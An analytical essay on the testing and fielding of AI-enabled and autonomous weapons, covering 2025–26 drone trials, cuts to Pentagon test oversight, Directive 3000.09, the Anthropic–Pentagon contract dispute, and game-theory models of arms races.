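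In October 2025 the British Army tried several companies' equipment at Haraka Storm, an exercise in Kenya. Stark, a company barely a year old, brought four Virtus drones and launched two, and both missed by a wide margin, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. One drone's battery caught fire. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Virtus also failed in a German trial. Stark answered that it relied on "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", and Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* cites people familiar with the trials as saying that existing contracts would not suffer.

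A British defence ministry source told Resilience Media that a company with no failures was probably not innovating hard enough. That is a fair defence of a trial, which exists to find faults when only a drone can be lost. But the officers who designed the drone part of the exercise also hoped to persuade sceptical colleagues to buy more loitering munitions. Several investors complained privately that some backers encouraged young companies to promise too much.

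Helsing's drone did well in the same exercise. British soldiers used it for 18 days without direct help from the company, according to Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*, which relied on a Helsing employee's account. In Ukraine, however, several of the drones failed to take off and lacked some of the promised AI features, according to an internal German military presentation from November 2025. Bloomberg reported on the presentation, and UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* summarises that report. Helsing told Kyiv Post that it did not know of the presentation, and rejected many of the findings.

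In December Germany's most senior officer, Carsten Breuer, cited a hit probability above 90 per cent for both drones in recent tests, as Kohanets and Frolova reported in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. POLITICO's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) then described defence ministry data showing that the HX-2 had reached its target in only five of 14 missions. According to the data, most of the failures were due to technical problems such as unstable video, not Russian defences. Later in 2026 the drone performed well in an exercise in Lithuania, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. soldiers test Helsing HX-2 AI strike drone achieving 15 kills*, and in a European Union trial in Portugal, which Rozouvan (2026) covered in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*.

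| Where the HX-2 flew | Who supplied the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Helsing | Close to or at 100% |
| German tests, late 2025 | General Breuer | Over 90% |
| Front line in Ukraine | German defence ministry data | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | Army Recognition | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Trial in Portugal, autumn 2026 | Helsing | 100% |

Helsing objected that 14 missions were too few to support any conclusion about the drone's performance in battle. Five successes in 14 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but they are enough to show that the drone was doing worse at the front than on the range. If each mission had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, five or fewer successes would happen about once in 800,000 sets of 14. Either the front was much harder than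 the trials, or the drones there differed from those in the trials, or both.

The contracts followed despite the doubts. In January, German lawmakers who specialise in defence saw no risk to the purchase, according to Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026). In February, the parliament's budget committee approved €268 million for each company. But it also capped overall spending well below what the ministry had wanted, as DW's *Budget panel approves drone deal for Lithuania brigade* (2026) reported, and made further orders depend on the drones proving mature. The government can also cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests.

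The testers have a great deal of power because the army may buy the drones in quantity only after they pass qualification. The committee set this condition, and the firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The Virtus passed its tests with live warheads in late August 2026, ten months after its misses in Kenya, and the HX-2 passed in November. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which reprints a statement from the German military, says that overall qualification is still under way and that future users have taken part in the tests from an early stage.

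Meanwhile, the procurement office wants first deliveries and training before the end of 2026, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026). A Danish reconnaissance regiment has already become the country's first unit to finish training on the Virtus, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

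The German arrangement is a better sign for the reliability argument than the F-35, because someone outside the manufacturer and the programme office can still refuse to buy the drones in quantity. That safeguard will be seriously tested if one of the drones fails a trial a few weeks before the brigade in Lithuania is due to receive it. The published results mostly cover hits, with much less on how often the software proposes the wrong target. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), however, a Ukrainian commander said that the HX-2 could not yet detect whether a target had already been destroyed.

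### When users get their way

In these cases somebody usually demanded a working weapon, but the demand was most effective when it came from someone with authority over the weapon's use or purchase. Nimitz could order his submarines to switch off an exploder, Weinberger could cancel a gun, and the German budget committee could withhold money. The marines aboard the V-22 had no such power. Ukrainian units can often change or abandon a drone within days, but an air force that has waited 20 years for a fighter has no alternative ready.

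Armed forces often raised their safety standards only after losses. In 1963 the US submarine Thresher sank during a dive with 129 people on board, and the Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a strict programme for certifying that submarines are safe to dive. Scharre credits such procedures with the submarine force's extremely low accident rate. An armed force can evidently keep up high standards for decades, at least where a failure kills a whole crew of its own people and becomes widely known.

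Most of the American military accepts more risk than that. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all US military deaths, and Scharre describes this as business as usual. Militaries train with dangerous equipment and do not expect to avoid every accident. A commander used to that may sincerely want a reliable weapon and still accept a few crashes to have it sooner.

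The table of parties does not include bystanders. Most of the faults that held up these weapons wasted shots or money or killed the military's own people, and they still took months or years to correct. If the loitering munition hit buses but rarely missed a tank, none of the four parties would have as strong a reason to delay it as the submarine crews had for complaining about their torpedoes.

### The trouble with notorious failures

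The older programmes are famous because they went wrong, which makes them poor evidence of how often skipped tests lead to disaster. Suppose that 14 out of 100 weapons programmes fail badly, and that 12 of those 14 had skipped important tests. Two very different histories could lie behind these numbers:

| | Programmes that skipped tests | Of these, failed badly | Programmes that did not | Of these, failed badly |
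|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping tests is dangerous | 60 | 12 (20%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Skipping tests makes no difference | 86 | 12 (14%) | 14 | 2 (14%) |

Someone who studied only the 14 failures would see the same thing in both histories. To tell the histories apart, they would also need to count the skipped tests in the 86 programmes that turned out well. In both histories, most of the programmes that skipped tests still turned out well, which may be why managers keep skipping them.

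These cases understate how often testing works, because few people remember a fault that testers found early and engineers fixed in a month. But they also leave out bad weapons that no one has yet used in a serious war, which biases them in the other direction. If the United States had stayed out of the Second World War, the Navy might have retired the Mark 14 torpedo still thinking it was a good weapon.

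Surveys of whole portfolios avoid some of this bias. The finding that only about half of the systems under Pentagon oversight met their reliability requirements came from an assessment of many programmes rather than a few scandals. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) likewise found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Neither finding shows how many programmes skipped tests or whether those programmes had worse results.

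The Mark 14 shows that people who want reliable weapons cannot always delay fielding, so the fourth premise is false if it means they always can. Half a dozen programmes are too few to establish whether they usually can, and for recent autonomous systems even the basic numbers may be missing. The Pentagon has not published how many drones Replicator delivered, so nobody outside can work out what share failed.

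## US rules and offices that require testing

The United States has had laws and Pentagon rules on weapons testing for decades, which suggests that a military's wish for working weapons isn't enough to produce honest tests. Since 2025, the Pentagon's civilian leaders have loosened several of these requirements. If the need for reliable weapons is a strong enough incentive, this should make little difference, because the armed forces will keep testing AI-enabled weapons anyway.

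### Why Congress created an independent test office

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had tested the weapons they wanted to buy and judged the results themselves, and members of both parties had come to distrust what the services told them. The office's director answers to the secretary of defense and reports to Congress, so a service that wants a weapon cannot rewrite the evaluation. Within two years the office had helped end the Sergeant York gun program.

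US law requires a major weapons programme to finish operational testing, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing to report to Congress, before full production begins. These steps came too late to change much for the F-35, but the law still gives a say to officials who lose nothing if a weapon is late.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon added rules for autonomous weapons in 2012, in Directive 3000.09, and revised them in 2023. The directive requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding. It also requires testers to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and to look for unanticipated behaviour. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. These testing requirements also apply to semi-autonomous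 weapons and to weapons outside DOT&E's oversight.

The directive also requires reviewers to check, before development, that the planned tests will establish reliability to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". In the cost-per-hit formula, officials must therefore count *h* × *H*, the expected harm from dangerous failures, even if the commander who wants the weapon would set *s* close to zero. A loitering munition that might hit a bus needs more trials than one that can only crash in a field. But the directive gives no figure, so officials have to decide how many flights, in how many kinds of weather, are enough.

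The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but as the directive is worded, this power does not cover the testing rules. A waiver would still weaken those rules, because no senior official would have to check the test results before units received the weapon.

Some weapons were always exempt from the review, and the Pentagon widened these exemptions in 2023. One new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense (2023) that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", because almost any attack by a drone in enemy territory could be described as self-defence. Another change lets operators supervise a base's automatic defences over a network instead of on site. If the network fails, the weapon may still fire with nobody watching. Breaking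 Defense noted that this could save lives in a missile attack, or kill people through a fault like Patriot's in 2003.

### How often the senior review has been used

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. By early 2023, officials would not discuss particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) called this silence a de facto standard. Little had changed when DefenseScoop published *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

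An innocent explanation for the early years is that the directive does not cover laboratory work and field experiments, and in 2023 even the most advanced American autonomous weapons were still at that stage. Scharre also said that the 2012 version lacked instructions for starting a review. Developers may have kept an operator in charge of target selection partly to avoid a review.

The Pentagon did not intend the directive to hold back autonomous weapons. Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, said it does not prohibit any particular weapon, and Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Because the Pentagon keeps the reviews secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon or sent one back for more tests.

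### The cuts to DOT&E

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop all work not required by law. He cut most of its civilian posts, removed all but one of its senior executives and ended its contractors' support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. In a memo quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

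| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Civilian staff | 106 | 45 (September 2025) |
| Programmes overseen | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per civilian | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The last row is a simple division, and it probably understates the extra work because it leaves out the lost contractors. The office also now oversees fewer programmes. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation, but others left because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

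GAO reported on the effects in June 2026. The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, said they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They described a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A halted contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Defense News reported that one of the two directorates the office closed had handled emerging technologies.

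GAO's other concern was the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that lets the services skip many of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these efforts, and by February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110. Action officers feared that the services could choose the fast track to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. A loitering munition might take this route because it is small, cheap and wanted quickly.

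These officers had an interest in defending their own office, and GAO reported a risk, not a case in which a faulty weapon had reached troops. But such a case would now be harder to discover. GAO called the danger "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning unrecorded faults that troops inherit. As of May 2026, the office had also not sent Congress an overdue report on how the cuts had affected testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for the next fiscal year.

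### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth explained his general reasoning in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something that turns out badly, and operational risk is the chance that troops fight without what they need. Many commanders would accept that tradeoff for a drone that sometimes crashes. It makes less sense for a drone with a hidden and dangerous fault, because the bad purchase then endangers the troops in battle.

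Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in a strategy that the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with rules on contracts, hiring and data. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and told the Pentagon's AI office to get new commercial models to the military within 30 days of their public release. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

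The board's powers make the source of each rule important.

| Requirement | Source | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major weapons before full production | Law | Congress |
| Realistic testing of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The defense secretary |
| Two senior approvals for autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The defense secretary, or the deputy secretary in urgent cases |
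| Six tenets for "responsible AI" | A 2021 memo | No waiver needed, because they are guidance |

The first requirement is the only one the board clearly cannot waive. The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the board's power to waive "non-statutory requirements" could be read to cover it, because the directive is Pentagon policy and not law.

Hegseth also made project leaders report to their superiors every month on how fast they deploy AI, and the AI office must measure how much people use it and how much it helps their missions. None of these measures is an error rate. Measuring mission impact would expose software that often wastes shots, because it would be of little help to users. But a targeting tool that regularly picked out the wrong people could still score well on speed, use and impact, as Lavender probably would have.

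The 30-day target mainly affects general-purpose models, which staff officers use to analyse intelligence or plan operations. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so its testing rules may not apply to the software with the shortest deadline. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would bring some of this software under the directive.

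A later order on defences against drones went further in discouraging delay. In November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use such defences as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The order still requires legal reviews, but an official who wants more trials now has to explain the delay in writing. Vincent describes no similar duty to record the risk of acting too soon. The 2001 GAO study found that programme managers already had reasons to postpone difficult tests, and this order gives the officials above them a reason not to ask for any.

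Orders to move quickly do not always work. The strategy's seven showcase projects had until July 2026 to give their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon missed the deadline and did not explain why. As with Replicator, the delay is not evidence of caution.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In the same strategy, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to all contracts for AI services. This led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic refused to drop either limit. The Pentagon was relying on Claude at the time, including for targeting in the war with Iran.

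The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its position on weapons in February 2026. He said that the best models at the time were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that supplying them for this would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and said they might one day be important for national defence.

The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a product, provided the use is lawful. There is a serious case for this, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and because Directive 3000.09 already required tests of autonomous weapons, whoever supplied the software. A force that depends on a model also needs to know that the supplier will not restrict it during a war, since a system that its maker can switch off is unreliable, though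 not in the sense Amodei meant.

Both sides appealed to reliability, but they were worried about different failures. The Pentagon feared that the software would be unavailable when commanders needed it, which would hurt the military itself. Anthropic was concerned that the software would work as a product but attack the wrong people, and much of that harm would fall on outsiders. The cost-per-hit calculation also depended on this difference between harm to the military and harm to outsiders.

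In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon also turned to other suppliers, and on 1 May it increased the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry note that it did not make a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

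Suppliers normally lose money when a weapon is late, so they rarely hold back a product because it is not reliable enough. Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier can do this, but that it has little power to delay fielding once its competitors are willing to sell. In June 2026 the company and the Pentagon were still in a legal dispute. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote that month that nobody had settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set such limits.

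### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. Freedberg (2026) reported in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that part of it responds to the Anthropic dispute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or substantially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a temporary waiver.

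Trump ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but he also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". To count as robust, a system must maintain its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions. A drone that fails after the first snowfall would not qualify. These requirements are among the policies that companies must respect, so an agency could in principle drop a supplier that repeatedly delivers unreliable AI.

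The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Nguyen therefore reads it as an attempt to demand both speed and safeguards. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum provides no funding for this work and makes no office responsible for making sure AI is reliable. That is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum does say who must write the testing methods, though it doesn't say who can stop a system that fails them.

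Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. No new version was public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore still the only public guide to what tests an American autonomous weapon must pass, and nobody outside the government can say whether the new version will require more testing or less.

Horowitz wrote that experts had already expected an update and that it makes sense given how fast the technology is changing. He found more continuity than change in NSPM-11 as a whole, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use.

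In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then withdraw the right to use the bases or fly over their territory. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target. If Gallego is right, the US military could lose access it values highly by harming foreign civilians, so a far-sighted commander would have a selfish reason to demand tests that guard against such harm. But a commander might gain from fielding a weapon early and leave a different commander to lose a base later.

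The Pentagon is setting up Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters it announced in September. A memo of 30 November set deadlines for nominating a commander, creating careers in robotics and asking Congress for new powers to buy equipment. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027. None of the milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) concerns testing.

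### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

GAO looked directly at AI projects in a second report, published in October 2026. It surveyed ten officials who were working on ten projects, including software that identifies targets and tools that help with tactical decisions. The questions concerned the 2021 tenets for responsible AI, which encourage testing and continuous monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives these answers:

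| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in real operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not match the tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

GAO's ten projects are a very small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

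The first answer is also easy to misread, because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them. The other four projects may be more worrying. The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to excuse, because Directive 3000.09 requires officials to confirm, before fielding an autonomous weapon, that monitoring is in place.

GAO also found a staff shortage, and this finding does not depend on the sample. The Pentagon division that teaches project teams about responsible AI was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and to define more clearly who oversees responsible AI, but had not acted on either by late October.

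### The case against the old procedures

Some of Hegseth's critics also wanted the old system changed. Kane and Chaudhry write that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed since early 2025 were "long overdue for removal". They argue that the traditional approach, in which testers approve a system once and the military uses it for years, cannot work for AI models that do many jobs and keep changing. If a model's maker replaced it after four months, a year of trials on it would be largely wasted.

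The old procedures also had a poor record. DOT&E was fully staffed when the V-22 programme cut its tests, when the F-35 went into production before its first flight, and in 2015, when IDA found many systems falling short of their reliability requirements. One could fairly conclude that much of this work produced paperwork and delay but not dependable weapons.

However, that is a stronger argument for changing how testers work than for having fewer of them. In several of those programmes, the testers found the faults or asked for more tests, and other officials went ahead anyway. Cutting staff may not make testing quicker either, because an officer with too many test plans to examine may take longer to get to each one. The savings are also small compared with the cost of one bad weapon. The government spent $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York before cancelling it, about six times what Hegseth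 expected to save in a year, even without adjusting for inflation.

Testing AI models often enough to keep up with their updates would take more people and equipment. Kane and Chaudhry mainly complain that the Pentagon has removed the old barriers without building this capacity. Building a test range and training staff takes years, much longer than removing a rule.

The loosening counts against the simplest form of the reliability argument, because the pressure to test less came from the top of the Pentagon. Hegseth and his officials also want weapons that work, but they judged that waiting was the greater danger. The loosening does not show that the armed forces have stopped caring about reliability, since the services keep their own test agencies and some programme offices may test just as thoroughly without DOT&E oversight.

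### Resistance in Congress

The strongest resistance has come from Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, together with criteria for testing them. DOT&E would have to make sure the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might reveal rare faults that no single unit would notice. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

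Writing the review into law would put it beyond the powers of the Barrier Removal Board and stop Hegseth from weakening it with a new directive. The proposals came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Reed had earlier called the cuts to DOT&E "reckless and damaging".

The committee supported the military's use of autonomous weapons. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and backed a new command for robotics. Its members evidently believed that the military could field such weapons widely and still test them, but might not test them unless the law required it.

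The full Senate and the House of Representatives still had to agree to the draft. In the previous year's act, Congress had already told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. GAO has asked lawmakers to consider putting fast-track programmes explicitly under DOT&E's authority.

A law requiring testing would not be enough by itself. Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff but left its legal duties in place, and its officers said they could not oversee all their programmes properly. The Senate committee's draft would give the office more to do, so the draft's effect on autonomous weapons would depend on whether Congress also paid for the people to test them.

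## Fear of falling behind a rival

Hegseth justified his push for faster deployment by describing military AI as a race. The fifth premise of the reliability argument is that the wish for reliable weapons outweighs both the fear of losing such a race and the need to act fast in combat. Fear of a rival is a serious problem for the argument because it can sway people who care a great deal about reliability. A general may know that the loitering munition needs winter trials and still think that waiting for them is more dangerous than skipping them, because a hostile neighbour is equipping its army with a similar weapon.

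### Arms races and security dilemmas

Paul Scharre, of CNAS, takes this fear seriously but thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition behind it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which rivals are in an arms race when competition makes their military spending grow by more than 10 per cent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget, which is far too little to meet that definition.

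Scharre instead sees a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure and lead them to respond. This can happen even if nobody wants a war. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

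Militaries that fear falling behind a rival in AI could respond by testing less, which is how a race to the bottom on safety would begin. Scharre thinks that militaries without competitors might manage the risk of accidents well enough, but that rivalry could make them accept systems that are more likely to fail.

The belief that rivals are racing is enough to create pressure to cut testing, whatever anyone is actually spending. CNAS (2019) warned that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, not falling behind. People who cut tests may not feel that they are taking a bigger risk. Scharre notes that pressure can distort an organisation's view of a danger, which researchers have named as one cause of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger.

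His evidence is mostly by analogy. He cites the V-22 programme, whose managers skipped tests to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a foreign rival. He also suggests that competition between companies may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. His article has no example of a military cutting tests of an AI weapon because it feared another country.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 paper on ethics, argues that AI may nevertheless make the security dilemma worse than older weapons did. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show what software a drone is running. Even a good estimate of a rival's AI soon goes out of date. The same software may be used for attack or defence, and states have too little experience of such weapons to agree on what they can do. A government that knows so little about a rival's AI may assume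 the worst.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, doubts that even the winner of such a competition would be safe. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he points out that military superiority may deter attacks but cannot deter accidents. The military technology that a leading state invents also spreads quickly, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and some of their accidents could harm the leading state too.

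### A game between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows when fear of a rival outweighs the wish for reliability. In the game, two hostile states have each developed a loitering munition, and each can either finish testing it or field it early.

- Fielding early costs a state *A* = 10 in failures that testing would have prevented.
- War breaks out during the testing period with probability *q*.
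- An untested weapon works with probability *r* = 0.6.
- If only the rival has fielded its weapon when war comes, and the weapon works, the state that is still testing loses *L* = 100.
- If only one's own state has fielded its weapon, and the weapon works, it gains *G* = 50.
- If both have fielded early, the weapons cancel each other out and each state loses only *A*.

One state's expected result is then:

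| | The rival tests | The rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| This state tests | 0 | −*q* × *r* × *L* |
| This state fields early | *q* × *r* × *G* − *A* | −*A* |

If the rival tests, fielding early is better when *qrG* is more than *A*, which means *q* is above *A*/(*rG*) = 10/30, or about 0.33. If the rival fields early, doing the same is better when *qrL* is more than *A*, which means *q* is above *A*/(*rL*) = 10/60, or about 0.17. The next table gives an example from each of the three ranges of *q*.

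| Chance of war (*q*) | If the rival tests | If the rival fields early | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Test: 0; field: −7 | Test: −6; field: −10 | Test, whatever the rival does |
| 0.25 | Test: 0; field: −2.5 | Test: −15; field: −10 | Do the same as the rival |
| 0.50 | Test: 0; field: +5 | Test: −30; field: −10 | Field early, whatever the rival does |

When war is unlikely, the reliability argument holds and both states test. When the chance of war is above a third, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both field early and lose 10 each, although both would do better if both tested.

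When the chance of war is between 17 and 33 per cent, the result depends on what each state expects of the other, as Scharre's argument would suggest. At 25 per cent, a state should field early if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do so. Two governments that prefer testing could therefore both skip it because each has misjudged the other.

States are also more likely to abandon longer tests, because war is more likely to come before they finish. If the chance of war is 10 per cent each year, the chance that it comes during testing is 10 per cent for a one-year programme, 19 per cent for two years and 34 per cent for four. The same two states would complete the one-year tests and abandon the four-year ones.

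Unreliability can discourage states from fielding early in two ways. Failures that hurt the state itself increase *A*. If *A* were 100 instead of 10, as it might be for a system that launches nuclear weapons, both states would test even if war were certain. Failures that only waste a shot reduce *r*. If *r* were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the two thresholds would rise from 0.17 and 0.33 to 0.5 and 1. Neither state would then ever gain by fielding first, and each would do best to test whatever its rival did, unless war was more likely than not.

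However, a lower *r* weakens the race only if both sides believe it is lower. Suppose that the weapons work 20 per cent of the time and that there is a 60 per cent chance of war. If both governments know this, each will test as long as it expects the other to. But if one of them believes its engineers' promises and thinks the weapons work 60 per cent of the time, it will field early whatever its rival does. The better-informed government then faces an expected loss of 12 if it keeps testing and 10 if it doesn't, so it fields a weapon that it knows to be poor. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable, examines how hype about new technology affects decisions on testing and fielding. Such hype would raise leaders' estimate of *r* without changing *r* itself.

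Harm to outsiders increases *A* only to the extent that leaders take it into account. Suppose that each early fielding also causes the rival a loss of 10, through the kind of accident that worries Danzig. Neither state's choice changes, because testing its own weapon can't prevent the other's accidents. But each state now loses 20 when both field early.

Assuming that two fielded weapons cancel out makes early fielding look better than it should, because a drone that fails gives no protection. If each state can still win or lose when only one of the two weapons works, the lower threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.21 when *r* is 0.6, and from 0.5 to 0.83 when *r* is 0.2, so unreliability restrains states more than in the simple version. The game also leaves out partial testing and any effect of early fielding on the likelihood of war.

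Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment implies that *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *A*. This may be true for some weapons but not others. A jam-resistant drone that sometimes crashes has a low *A*, while software that might mistake an exercise for an invasion has a very high one.

### What makes a race more dangerous

Researchers have studied more elaborate versions of this problem, mostly for races to develop a powerful new technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster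 at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a benefit of *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and a disaster is now more likely if it does, which costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

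*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

For two bitter enemies with *μ* = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5, so half of all such races end in disaster. Putting other numbers into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
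| Same, but skill matters more (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same as the first, but half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as the first, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These races are safer when there are fewer competitors, when the competitors are less hostile to each other, and when success depends more on skill than on taking risks. They are more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks.

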